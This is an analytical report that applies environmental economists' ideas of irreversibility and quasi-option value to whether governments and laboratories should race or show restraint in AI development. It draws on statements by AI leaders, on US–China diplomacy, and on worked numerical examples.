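# Reversibility and Option Value in the Choice Between Racing and Restraint in AI

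## The choice between racing and restraint, and what makes a choice irreversible

Governments and companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide how fast to develop it before they know how dangerous it is. They can race, developing more capable AI as fast as possible to stay ahead of a rival or catch one. Or they can practise restraint by deliberately slowing, pausing or capping development, alone or with others. Some defenders of each course say that the other is irreversible. In the 1970s, economists studying decisions about the natural environment worked out that when better information may arrive later, a choice that keeps other choices open has extra value for that reason alone. Whether this extra value favours racing or restraint depends on which steps governments and companies can actually reverse.

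### Who chooses, and between what

A handful of laboratories train the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead in the United States, and the main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. Governments, chiefly the American and the Chinese, can regulate these firms and can also try to restrict a rival country's access to compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips in data centres) needed to train and run AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the limit for licensed Chinese buyers at the H200, a second-tier chip from the American firm Nvidia. That same week in November, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Laboratories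 therefore choose between racing and restraint within limits set by a larger choice their governments are making.

In a 2026 essay written in a personal capacity, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, divides forms of restraint mainly into those one actor can exercise alone and those that require several.

An actor can burn a lead on its own, where a lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. A laboratory that is nine months ahead can stop for up to nine months to do safety work without falling behind, and it needs nobody's permission. But the pause can last only as long as the lead, which may be short if everyone is racing, perhaps even to gain a lead they can later burn. An actor can also drop out of the race, slowing or stopping even though it will fall behind. Carlsmith lists several motives for this. The risks of going on may be too high, or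 the actor may refuse to be the one that destroys humanity even if someone else would do it anyway. It may also hope to ease the pressure on the others a little, or want to follow the policy it wishes everyone in its position would follow. A laboratory that drops out can still publish safety research for the rest to use, but the firms still racing will continue to create the danger it left to avoid.

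Collective restraint, in which several actors slow down because of an arrangement among themselves or with an outside body, is the remedy for that gap. It could take the form of national regulation that binds every company in a country, a treaty, or an international inspectorate modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. All the parties may join voluntarily, or one powerful country may impose the arrangement. Carlsmith thinks national restraint has a better chance than international restraint because solving coordination problems of this sort is a large part of what states are for, but he is still fairly pessimistic about it. International restraint is harder, he thinks, because no international body has a state's powers, and it is unclear that anyone should want one that did.

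Restraint also need not mean a full stop. Carlsmith prefers a regime that forbids dangerous steps, lets safety research continue, and has a procedure for approving the next stage once developers meet the standard for it. He also distinguishes using restraint from preparing the means to slow down in case stronger evidence of danger turns up, which he calls "building the brakes." According to Fortune (2026), employees of several AI companies asked for something close to this in July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools the world would need to "pace" development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. They were particularly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors with little human work.

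### The position in late 2026

Two heads of leading laboratories have said publicly that they would like more time. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause to let regulation and society catch up if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. The blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the journalist Robert Wright's account of the exchange, in which Hassabis began his answer with "I think so."

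Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, appeared with Hassabis in another session. Amodei expected AI that could do everything humans can within perhaps one or two years, and Hassabis expected it in five to ten. Amodei said that he preferred the longer timeline, but that the field could not slow down to it because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". If the United States stopped selling chips to China, he said, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident that the two of them could work that out. In Carlsmith's terms, Amodei thought restraint among American firms was achievable and restraint between countries was close to impossible.

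Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* credits Amodei with saying at that session, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." The World Economic Forum's transcript, which speech-recognition software produced and which may contain errors, attributes these words to Hassabis. In the transcript they also respond to a different remark, the moderator's hope that powerful AI would take longer to arrive. On this evidence, Hassabis endorsed a pause provided the others joined, while Amodei endorsed a slower pace but doubted that anyone could enforce it.

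The two presidents have gone less far. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expected a fourth meeting in Miami in December. In September the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which match closely. Yet in the same week both men rejected calls from the American technology industry to slow development, according to the Al Jazeera report *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026).

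After Shenzhen, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. The Chinese account, quoted in Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), referred to preventing security risks and keeping AI "always under human control". Bessent added that the leaders wanted a human involved in any major military action. The two leaders still differed on regulation, with Trump warning that rules could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Chinese officials suspect that American calls for a slowdown are a way of holding China back, according to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). None of this amounts to restraint, because neither government committed to slowing, pausing or capping anything, and a channel for incidents is at most one part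 of a mechanism for slowing down.

### Two claims about what cannot be undone

Advocates of racing argue that a country or laboratory that slows down gives up its lead, and that a rival that passes it may then use its own AI to pull further ahead, so that the lead is never regained. If the rival is an authoritarian state, they argue, the loss could shape the world permanently. Bessent made part of this case in November when he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, but he did not argue for the further premise that a lost lead can never be regained.

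Advocates of restraint argue that safety research needs time. If developers build each generation of AI before anyone has learned to control it, one failure could kill or permanently disempower humanity, whereas developers can resume work if a pause proves unnecessary.

Each side therefore argues that the other side's mistake is the one nobody could correct, and both may be right. Carlsmith, who takes the danger of losing control of AI very seriously, also counts unwise concessions to authoritarian regimes among the ways restraint could do more harm than good. But "cannot be undone" means several different things here, and a fair comparison has to distinguish them.

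### Degrees of irreversibility

Undoing a choice means recovering the options one had before making it, which can take more than stopping. If a laboratory pauses its work and a rival overtakes it, the laboratory can end the pause by resuming work, but it has not undone the pause because it is still behind.

Let *c* be the cost of undoing the choice, *v* the value of the options that undoing it would recover, *d* the time that undoing it takes, and *h* the time left until those options stop being useful. The choice is reversible if *c* is no greater than *v* and *d* is no greater than *h*. It is irreversible for practical purposes if no amount of money or time would bring the old options back, if undoing it would cost more than those options are worth, or if undoing it would take too long for them to be of use. The first condition, strict impossibility, either holds or doesn't, while the other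 two are matters of degree and change with the circumstances.

The time condition matters a great deal in the AI debate because people disagree so widely about *h*. Suppose a country that let its chip supply run down would need three years to rebuild it. The country could still recover before the most powerful systems arrived on the timeline Hassabis gave at Davos, five to ten years, but not on Amodei's timeline of one to two years. The two men could agree about how long rebuilding takes and still disagree about whether the decision was reversible.

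How reversible a choice is also depends on who has to reverse it. A laboratory can end its own pause alone, but to regain a lost lead it must either move faster than its rival, which the rival will resist, or persuade the rival to slow down. With collective restraint the asymmetry is reversed, because every party must consent before a joint pause can begin, while any one of them can end it. Carlsmith mentions a change of political leadership as one way a party might pull out, and the remaining parties cannot restore the agreement without that party. A working agreement is therefore harder to get back than a race, which is some reason to protect an agreement that exists.

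An irreversible act is one the actor cannot take back, whatever its consequences, while an irreversible outcome is a state of the world that nobody can leave, such as human extinction or one government's permanent dominance. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models both. Two firms improve their technology at a steady speed until they stop. Stopping is the irreversible act, because a firm that has stopped can never start again. The irreversible outcome is a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits, and it is a risk while either firm is still advancing. The risk comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so a firm that stops keeps earning from what it has already built. The disaster can be thought of as happening when the leading firm crosses some unknown level of capability.

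The model shows how an act that looks easy to reverse can still be dangerous. A firm can always stop before the next step, and it loses nothing by continuing until disaster strikes. The disaster happens by chance and does permanent harm, even though the firm could have stopped the day before. The model also assumes that a firm that stops can never restart, which is a simplification. Real laboratories can restart, and the two camps disagree about how much stopping sets them back.

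### Three cases

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone with the hardware can run or alter it. Once strangers have copied the files, publication is irreversible in the strict sense. The developer can take down its own copy but can't control the others, and an agreement with a rival government would help little because the holders may be anywhere. By contrast, a developer can reverse a decision to keep weights private at any time. Whether publication leads to an irreversible outcome depends on the model. A weak model may be obsolete within a year and harm no one, but one that helps people attack computer networks could do lasting damage before defenders catch up. Some Chinese developers now act as if they see this difference. Thorbecke reports that Zhipu carried out security reviews before releasing the weights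 of its GLM 5.3 in stages, and that Alibaba has kept its more powerful version closed. Developers can't retract any stage of a staged release, but they have time to learn something before the next one.

A developer that decides to build a data centre can change course alone. It can cancel the project halfway, switch the machines off, sell the chips or rent them out for other work. It cannot recover all of the money, so the decision is costly to reverse, though often only mildly so. Declining to build can be worse, even though it looks safer, because the reversal may come too late. A developer that declines may change its mind next year, but it will not have the computing power until construction ends. A data centre is also large and fixed in place, which may give rivals leverage over it. Carlsmith notes that countries could agree to build their data centres in ways that leave them open to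 attack, in case cooperation breaks down. Each side could then reverse the other's construction without its consent.

*Signing a one-year pause.* The act itself is the easiest of the three to undo, because the agreement expires by itself and a party can leave early, but the outcome depends on what the rival does. If a leader is eight months ahead and both sides stop for the year, it is still eight months ahead at the end, though the restart may be abrupt because unused chips and ideas will have accumulated (an overhang). If the rival secretly continues at its old speed, the damage depends on the detection lag, the time between a rival's stopping or restarting and the other side's learning of it. With a lag of five months, the leader resumes with three months of its lead left. If it learns nothing until the year is over, it resumes four months behind. Even though the pause has ended on schedule,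 whether the leader can win back those four months depends on chips, skilled people and how fast the rival's new methods spread.

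## Quasi-option value: what it is worth to keep a choice open

A decision-maker who knows that a step is irreversible still has to work out how much to give up to postpone it. Under the environmental economists' method, that amount can be large or close to nothing, depending on how much the decision-maker can expect to learn by waiting.

### Wild land

In *The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (1972), the economist Anthony Fisher and colleagues turned from pollution to the loss of whole environments, as when a company clear-cuts a redwood forest or a government builds a hydroelectric project in the Grand Canyon. The gains from such projects are fairly easy to forecast, but the losses are harder because nobody knows what a wild place will turn out to contain. In *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (1983), Fisher and Krutilla pointed out that most endangered species were undiscovered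 and lived in tropical forests that people were clearing for farmland and fuel, and that one of these species might yield a cancer drug or a perennial corn.

Analysts usually handled this uncertainty by weighting each possible value of the land by its probability, and recommended development if its expected benefits exceeded those of preservation. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, found that this procedure favors development too much when development is irreversible and better information is on its way. An owner who preserves the land can still develop it later if the new information favors development, but an owner who develops it can't reverse the decision. Arrow and Fisher called the value of being able to decide again with better information quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in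 Environmental Economics*, granted that it may seem irrational to plan as if no new information were coming, but added that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, had done so.

The term includes "quasi" because other economists had already used "option value" in 1971 for a different, static measure that depends on people's dislike of risk and can be positive or negative. Quasi-option value exists even for someone who doesn't dislike risk and cares only about average outcomes.

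Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied the same problem using the example of a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests, and called the result the "irreversibility effect". According to *Man of Merit* (Linnemer, 2026), Henry published theory in leading journals throughout the 1970s while also carrying out detailed case studies of environmental decisions.

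Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, later put figures on a partly hypothetical case. Researchers had found a perennial wild relative of corn in a remote mountain region of the Mexican state of Jalisco, and the plant would have been lost if somebody had developed the land first. Fisher and Hanemann assumed that preserving the land had a 25 percent chance of bringing any benefit, worth at most $6.82 billion a year, and that developing it had a 90 percent chance, worth at most $7 billion. The expected benefit was $3.111 billion for future development and $0.763 billion for future preservation.

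An owner who went by those averages would expect to develop the land eventually, and would start now if that brought even a dollar more this period than preserving it. But the plant might be worth more than the development, and an owner who waits will learn whether it is. Fisher and Hanemann calculated that this information was worth $0.328 billion, so the owner should develop now only if the immediate gain is larger than that. They admitted to "cheating", since they already knew that the plant existed. Even so, the example shows that an option can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to an owner who will probably never use it.

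### The model in two periods

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, sets out the theory in a two-period model that applies easily to racing. In the first period, the decision-maker either acts or holds. Acting commits the decision-maker for both periods, while holding leaves the choice open in the second. The payoffs depend on a fact about the world, θ, which the decision-maker does not know in the first period but learns before the second begins. Traeger's examples of acting are altering an ecosystem and sinking money into an investment; in this report, acting means racing.

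The payoff is *u*₁ in the first period and *u*₂ in the second, and 1 means acting and 0 means holding. So *u*₂(0, 1, θ) is the second-period payoff to someone who held at first and acted later. E is the probability-weighted average over the possible values of θ. The value of holding depends on what the decision-maker can do afterwards.

If the decision-maker will learn θ and can then choose, holding is worth

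*V*ˡ(0) = *u*₁(0) + E[max{*u*₂(0, 0, θ), *u*₂(0, 1, θ)}].

If the decision-maker can act later but will know no more then than now, holding is worth

*V*ᵖ(0) = *u*₁(0) + max{E[*u*₂(0, 0, θ)], E[*u*₂(0, 1, θ)]}.

And if the choice is now or never, holding means never acting, which is worth

*V*ⁿ(0) = *u*₁(0) + E[*u*₂(0, 0, θ)].

The superscripts stand for learning, postponement and never. *V*ˡ(0) and *V*ᵖ(0) contain the same payoffs and differ only in the order of maximizing and averaging. In *V*ˡ(0) the maximum is inside the average because the decision-maker sees the facts before picking the better course, whereas in *V*ᵖ(0) it is outside because the decision-maker has to pick one course for every case. Acting at once has the same value under all three assumptions, *V*(1) = *u*₁(1) + E[*u*₂(1, 1, θ)], because the decision-maker cannot use news that arrives after the only decision.

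Quasi-option value is what learning adds for someone who holds:

QOV = *V*ˡ(0) − *V*ᵖ(0).

Simple option value is what the chance to act later adds even if no news comes:

SOV = *V*ᵖ(0) − *V*ⁿ(0).

Neither can be negative, because a decision-maker is always free to ignore the news and to let the chance go by.

The ordinary net present value of acting, NPV = *V*(1) − *V*ⁿ(0), compares acting now with never acting. Someone who could also act later needs to compare acting now with holding. Under Traeger's rule, they act now if NPV is greater than QOV + SOV and hold if it is smaller. This makes the right comparison because QOV and SOV add up to *V*ˡ(0) − *V*ⁿ(0), so subtracting NPV from their sum cancels *V*ⁿ(0) and leaves *V*ˡ(0) − *V*(1), the full advantage of holding over acting now.

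### A technology that may be hazardous

Suppose a government has to decide whether to race towards a new and more powerful kind of AI. The technology is hazardous with probability 0.3 and otherwise benign, and the government will know which by the start of the second period. In either state, the delay makes racing later worth 10 less than racing now, in arbitrary units.

| | Benign (0.7) | Hazardous (0.3) | Average |
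|---|---|---|---|
| Race now | 100 | −200 | 10 |
| Race later | 90 | −210 | 0 |
| Never race | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A government that compared only average payoffs would race now, since 10 is better than 0. If it holds and learns nothing, racing later is worth 0.7 × 90 − 0.3 × 210 = 0, the same as staying out for good, so the value of holding and the simple option value are both 0. If it holds and does learn, it races in the benign state and collects 90, and it stays out in the hazardous state and collects 0, so holding is worth 0.7 × 90 = 63. The quasi-option value is therefore 63, which exceeds the net present value of 10, so the government should hold.

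If the probability of hazard is instead 0.02 and everything else stays the same, racing now is worth 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 200 = 94, and holding with full learning is worth 0.98 × 90 = 88.2. The government should race, even though racing is as irreversible as before and the disaster is as bad. Most of the value of holding is now simple option value, because even a government that learned nothing would race later, for an expected value of 84. Learning adds only 4.2, which is the value of a 2 percent chance of avoiding a loss of 210.

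A government that holds loses 10 if the technology is benign and avoids a loss of 200 if it is hazardous. It should therefore be indifferent when the technology is twenty times as likely to be benign as hazardous, which puts the break-even probability of hazard at 1 in 21, or just under 5 percent. The prize of 100 does not affect this threshold because a government that holds still collects it if the technology is benign, minus the 10 lost to delay.

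| Probability of hazard | NPV | SOV | QOV | Advantage of holding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 94 | 84 | 4.2 | −5.8 | Race |
| 1 in 21 | 85.7 | 75.7 | 10 | 0 | Either |
| 0.1 | 70 | 60 | 21 | 11 | Hold |
| 0.3 | 10 | 0 | 63 | 53 | Hold |
| 0.6 | −80 | 0 | 36 | 116 | Hold |

Quasi-option value peaks at a hazard of 0.3. At that hazard, a government that had held but learned nothing would find racing later and never racing about equally good, so information is worth the most to it. At 0.6 the quasi-option value has fallen to 36, but the case for holding is much stronger because racing now is a bad bet whether or not anybody learns anything. The prospect of learning changes the decision only for hazards between 1 in 21 and 1 in 3. Below that range the government should race in any case, and above it holding has the higher expected value even if learning is ignored.

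The break-even hazard depends heavily on the payoffs. If racing now and meeting disaster yields −2,000 instead of −200, the break-even hazard falls to 1 in 201. If the disaster stays at −200 but the loss from delay is 50 instead of 10, it rises to 1 in 5. Two governments could therefore agree on the probability of hazard and on what a year of research would reveal, and still make opposite choices because one expects a larger loss from delay.

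The loss from delay need not be a fixed sum, either. In one of Traeger's examples, an investor can pay 1 now for an even chance of getting back 4 or nothing. Waiting one period would reveal the outcome, but the investor values a payoff one period away at a fraction β of the same payoff today. Investing now has a net present value of 1, the simple option value is β and the quasi-option value is β/2. The investor should wait only if the two option values together, 1.5β, exceed 1, which means that β must exceed two-thirds. A more impatient investor should invest immediately, despite the risk of losing the money.

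### Freeman's objection

Arrow and Fisher warned that irreversibility alone does not rule out an action. They wrote that its effect is "to reduce the benefits, which are then balanced against costs". Fisher and Hanemann (1985) quoted the passage in *Quasi-Option Value* when replying to the economist A. Myrick Freeman, who had denied that quasi-option value was always positive.

They argued that Freeman had confused two quantities. He had calculated *V*ˡ(0) − *V*(1), the total advantage of holding over acting, and called it the quasi-option value. That advantage can be negative, and in the example above it is −5.8 when the hazard is 0.02. But the quasi-option value at the same hazard is +4.2, because it measures the value of learning to a government that holds, which is positive even if that government would have done better to race.

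Freeman's own example had the same structure as the AI case. Development brought a known benefit in the first period and either a gain or a loss in the second. Fisher and Hanemann calculated that, if second-period development was beneficial on average, the quasi-option value was the possible loss multiplied by its probability. Immediate development was right whenever the known first-period benefit exceeded that expected loss. In their model, an analyst who overlooks coming information always understates the case for waiting, though often by too little to change the decision.

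They did agree with Freeman that nobody can estimate quasi-option value separately and then add it to a cost-benefit analysis, because it comes out of analyzing the whole sequence of decisions. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, warns against treating it as one more benefit of preservation. The same error is easy to make about AI. If someone has already counted the value of researchers foreseeing disasters during a pause, adding option value would count the same benefit twice, because the value of that foresight is the option value.

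Quasi-option value also differs from the value of information, which is the most a decision-maker should pay for the answer. Hanemann (1989) separated the two in *Information and the concept of option value*. At a hazard of 0.02, a government that is going to race now should pay nothing for a report that arrives next period, yet the quasi-option value is 4.2. At a hazard of 0.3, the report is worth 53, because it raises the value of the government's best plan from 10 to 63. The quasi-option value is higher, at 63, because it does not subtract the 10 that the government gives up by not racing now.

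Hanemann also found that some of the results need modifying when development can be partial. Traeger's model allows only "act" or "hold", but a laboratory can also slow down by a third, or train a large model without deploying it. The numbers above are therefore best used to see what the answer depends on.

### Other things people call option value

Much of the writing on business investment uses a different measure, from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. They treat the chance to invest as something like a financial option, which its holder may exercise at once or keep. The Dixit–Pindyck option value is the worth of the best plan when the decision-maker can wait and learn, minus the worth of the best plan when the choice is now or never:

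DPOV = max{*V*(1), *V*ˡ(0)} − max{*V*(1), *V*ⁿ(0)}.

At a hazard of 0.3, the Dixit–Pindyck value is 63 − 10 = 53. At 0.02 it is 94 − 94 = 0, because the government should not wait and so gains nothing from the option to do so. Fisher argued in 1997 that this value and quasi-option value were equivalent. Traeger, building on a 2005 correction by Mensink and Requate, shows that they are equal only in special cases, such as when net present value and simple option value are both zero. In the AI example this happens at a hazard of 1 in 3, where both measures equal 60. Traeger considers the Dixit–Pindyck value the simpler guide to a decision, since a positive value means that waiting is better, but finds quasi-option value and simple option value more useful for seeing where the value of waiting comes from.

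Even specialists define quasi-option value differently. The OECD chapter settles on the expected value of waiting minus the better of acting now and never acting. For the AI example, that definition gives 53 at a hazard of 0.3 and −5.8 at 0.02, while Traeger's gives 63 and 4.2. To interpret a claim about the "option value" of pausing AI, or of staying ahead, a reader has to know which value the writer subtracted from which.

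Everyday talk of "keeping our options open" involves no subtraction, and people are apparently bad at doing it in their heads. *Keeping doors open* (Shin and Ariely, 2004) reports four experiments in which participants played "door games" where some options would disappear if neglected. Participants spent extra effort and money to keep those options alive even when they seemed to have little interest in them. In Traeger's model, an option is worth nothing if no possible news would make it worth using. If racing now were worth only 8 in the benign state, for example, racing later would lose at least 2, and a government should give up nothing to keep that possibility open.

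### Assumptions that AI strategy strains

The theory assumes one decision-maker. The owner of a forest can wait because nobody else will cut it down in the meantime. If an AI laboratory waits, a rival may race and so change or remove the choice the laboratory was keeping open. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) derives how much liability for ruin a developer would have to bear before waiting regained its option value.

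It also assumes that waiting is fully reversible. In the AI example, a government that holds can still race next period, and it loses only 10 by waiting. An advocate of racing would say that it also loses a lead it may never regain. The forum post *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments* argues more generally that the benefits of a good action often shrink during a delay, and that sometimes nothing like the original action remains available.

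The last assumption is that information arrives by itself. Fisher and Hanemann conceded in 1985 that this is unrealistic, because someone usually has to pay for research. They thought the assumption did little harm in the cases they cared about, since biologists can study a plant without developing its habitat. It is much less clear whether researchers can learn what they need to know about advanced AI without building it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of work by the economist Joshua Gans, concludes that the case for a pause depends on learning during it, and that without such learning only a very worried policy-maker should want one.

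In the base example, at a hazard of 0.3, racing now is worth 10. If the government has some chance of getting a full answer by the second period and otherwise learns nothing, holding is worth 63 multiplied by that chance. Holding is therefore the better choice only if the chance is above about 16 percent.

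## When acting and waiting are both irreversible

The base example treats waiting as reversible, but advocates of racing think waiting can also cause permanent losses. Economists working on climate change faced the same problem in the 1990s. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, which is a reason to cut emissions before anyone knows how much harm they do. But there is also a reason to wait, because a power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke can't get its money back if the harm turns out to be small.

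### Sunk costs and sunk benefits

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, pointed out that these two irreversibilities bias ordinary cost-benefit analysis in opposite directions. Money spent on a policy is a sunk cost, so an analyst who ignores the option to wait will recommend the policy too readily. Preventing lasting damage is a "sunk benefit" that is permanently lost by waiting, and ignoring this leads the analyst to recommend the policy too late.

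Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, combines both kinds of irreversibility in one example. A policy to end emissions of a pollutant costs $2 billion, none of it recoverable. Without the policy, polluters emit 300,000 tons a year, and each ton does $20 of damage on average for every year it remains in the environment. The pollutant decays at 2 percent a year and the discount rate is 4 percent. The policy would prevent damage worth $2.5 billion, so by an ordinary calculation, adopting it at once yields a net gain of $0.5 billion. In ten years, however, society will know whether the annual damage is $10 or $30 a ton, which are equally likely. It can then adopt the policy if the damage is $30 and forgo it if the damage is $10.

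Waiting saves $1.330 billion on average, because society keeps its $2 billion for ten years and then has only an even chance of spending it. But waiting also costs $1.243 billion. Ten more years of pollution account for $0.824 billion of that, and the other $0.419 billion is the later damage society accepts if it learns the figure is $10 and never acts. Waiting is therefore better by $0.087 billion. Pindyck then changed the decay rate and the range of possible damage.

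| Decay rate | Possible damage per ton | Waiting saves ($bn) | Waiting forfeits ($bn) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 or $30 | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait |
| 1% | $10 or $30 | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act now |
| 2% | $0 or $40 | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait |
| 1% | $0 or $40 | 1.330 | 0.989 | Wait |

Both irreversibilities are present in every row, but the better choice changes. Halving the decay rate makes the pollution last longer and favours acting now. Widening the range of damage favours waiting, even though the worst case is now worse. Pindyck explains that a society that waits will adopt the policy in the bad case anyway, whether the damage is $30 or $40. Only the good case affects the value of waiting, because in that case society avoids spending $2 billion that it would regret. This reasoning works because ten more years of pollution do gradual damage. If one of those years could bring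 a catastrophe, the bad case would matter too.

The answer also depends on how much of the policy's cost is sunk. Pindyck considers a policy that society can scrap after ten years, recovering part of what it spent. With the figures in the first row, acting now becomes the better choice if society could recover more than about three-quarters of the $2 billion. In *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996), the economist Charles Kolstad similarly found that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it leaves more flexibility. Restraint that is easy to end can therefore be worth starting early, even when expensive and permanent restraint is not.

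### Why expecting to learn can favor less caution

*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) studies the tension between two precautions. Society may want to emit less today in case the damage is irreversible, or to invest less in pollution control in case the equipment turns out to be a waste. The prospect of faster learning lowers today's emissions if pollution control involves no sunk cost, as Arrow and Fisher's argument suggests, but it can raise or lower them if some of the cost is sunk.

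Even a single irreversibility does not always favor caution. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, compared decision-makers who face the same uncertainty today but expect to learn different amounts before their next decision. When the first step is all-or-nothing and fixes everything that follows, he found, as Arrow and Fisher had, that if holding back is right for someone who expects to learn little, it is also right for someone who expects to learn more. When the first step can vary in size, the result depends on how the value of a slightly larger step changes with later beliefs.

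Let *J*(*x*, π) be the best expected payoff available after a first step of size *x* to someone whose later beliefs are π. The slope of *J* with respect to *x* measures the value of enlarging the step a little. Better information spreads later beliefs further apart without changing their average. If the slope is a convex function of π, this spread raises the expected value of enlarging the step, so a decision-maker who expects to learn more takes a larger one. If the slope is concave, the decision-maker takes a smaller step. If it is neither, more information can push the choice either way.

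One of Epstein's examples is a planner who can pave farmland but can't restore it. An extra acre of farmland is valuable if the news favors farms, and the planner can still pave it in the next period if the news favors highways. A planner who expects better information therefore paves less today. Another example is a saver who will soon learn more about the return on investments. Money spent today is gone, but the prospect of better information leads the saver to spend less today only if their aversion to risk is fairly low (a coefficient of relative risk aversion below 1). A more risk-averse saver spends more today, because better information will help them manage whatever is left and so makes the future less worrying.

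If people expect to know more about climate change in twenty years and can adjust their emissions then, they may have less need to cut them now as insurance. Ulph and Ulph, in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither of Epstein's conditions, so economists could not assume that the prospect of learning justified deeper cuts. They then adapted an empirical climate model and found that, for most parameter values, society should cut emissions less today if it expects better information than if it expects none. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, likewise found that expected scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only under restrictive conditions on people's attitudes to risk.

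Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, thought that this literature had given up too much of the case for caution. Epstein's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it may still favor caution. They also considered the saver a special case, because the result requires someone who cares more about steady consumption than about total consumption.

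It isn't always obvious which first step leaves more freedom. A firm that can easily replace machines with workers stays flexible by buying few machines, while a firm that can't stays flexible by buying many. An AI laboratory faces a similar question when it decides how many chips to buy before it knows how fast it will want to go.

### Which irreversibility is stronger

Kolstad concluded that sunk investment in pollution control mattered more than lasting emissions. Kolstad and Toman took this to justify slightly weaker emissions controls than an analyst who ignored future learning would recommend, but they noted that economists had reached no consensus.

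Narain and Fisher (1998), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming*, found the reverse. In their model, people divide a fixed income between consumption, which emits greenhouse gas, and equipment that reduces emissions, while a catastrophe could happen at any time. When the gas stays in the air longer, people consume less and buy more equipment. When equipment is harder to turn back into consumption, they consume more in most cases, but by less than 1 percent in the simulations with learning. This effect disappears if the chance of catastrophe rises with the amount of gas in the air.

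Ulph and Ulph disagree with Narain and Fisher less than it seems, because the two pairs made different comparisons. Ulph and Ulph compared a society that expects to learn with one that doesn't, while Narain and Fisher compared long-lasting gas with gas that decays faster. Both could be right, since longer-lasting gas could justify lower emissions while the prospect of learning justified higher ones.

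Much of the remaining difference comes from definitions. Kolstad and the Ulphs treated emissions as irreversible if nobody could remove the gas, even if it decayed naturally. That restriction matters only if later news would make people want negative emissions. Narain and Fisher also required a decay rate close to zero. Kolstad counted equipment as sunk if it wore out slowly, whereas Narain and Fisher counted it as sunk only if its owner could not convert it to another use. They also allowed emissions to change the chance of catastrophe, which neither Kolstad nor the Ulphs did. People have more reason to cut emissions when doing so lowers that risk.

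Narain and Fisher's simulations are a fairly mild test. They compare gas that decays by 30 percent a period with gas that decays by 50 percent, and equipment that is half convertible with equipment that is fully convertible. The ranking of the two effects could depend on the size of these changes. Narain and Fisher later obtained the same ranking in a theoretical model without learning, in *The Optimal Control of a Stock Pollutant with Sunk Capital* (2000). Their 1998 theory also allows an odd exception. If longer-lasting gas raises the risk of catastrophe steeply enough, people may do best to consume more now because they may not get the chance later.

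Pommeret and Prieur (2009), in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, included both irreversibilities in one model and found that the cost of the policy determines which has the larger effect. If cleaning up later is cheap, society can pollute more today than it would if it ignored both irreversibilities, but if cleaning up later is expensive, it should pollute less. The effects cancel at a cost of about $10 per ton of carbon dioxide. Pommeret and Prieur used $27.28, from a 2007 climate model by the economist William Nordhaus, and at that cost society should pollute less. By the same logic, a government that could halt AI development cheaply later can go further now than one that couldn't.

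### The chance of losing the lead for good

Developing AI resembles emitting a lasting gas if each advance adds to a permanent danger. Giving up a lead resembles sinking money into pollution control. The base example includes only the danger. To include the lead as well, let *q* be the chance that holding loses it permanently, and let the government's payoff in that case be −50. These figures are illustrations, not estimates.

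At a hazard of 0.3, holding is still worth 63 if the lead survives. Its value is now

*V*(hold) = 63(1 − *q*) − 50*q* = 63 − 113*q*.

Racing now is worth 10, so holding is better if *q* is below 53/113, or about 0.47.

The risk to the lead changes both sides of the decision rule. Quasi-option value falls from 63 to 63(1 − *q*), because information is useless to a government that can no longer act on it. The net present value of racing rises from 10 to 10 + 50*q*, because never racing now carries its own risk. At the break-even point both are about 33.5, so the prospect of learning still favors holding but no longer outweighs the net present value of racing.

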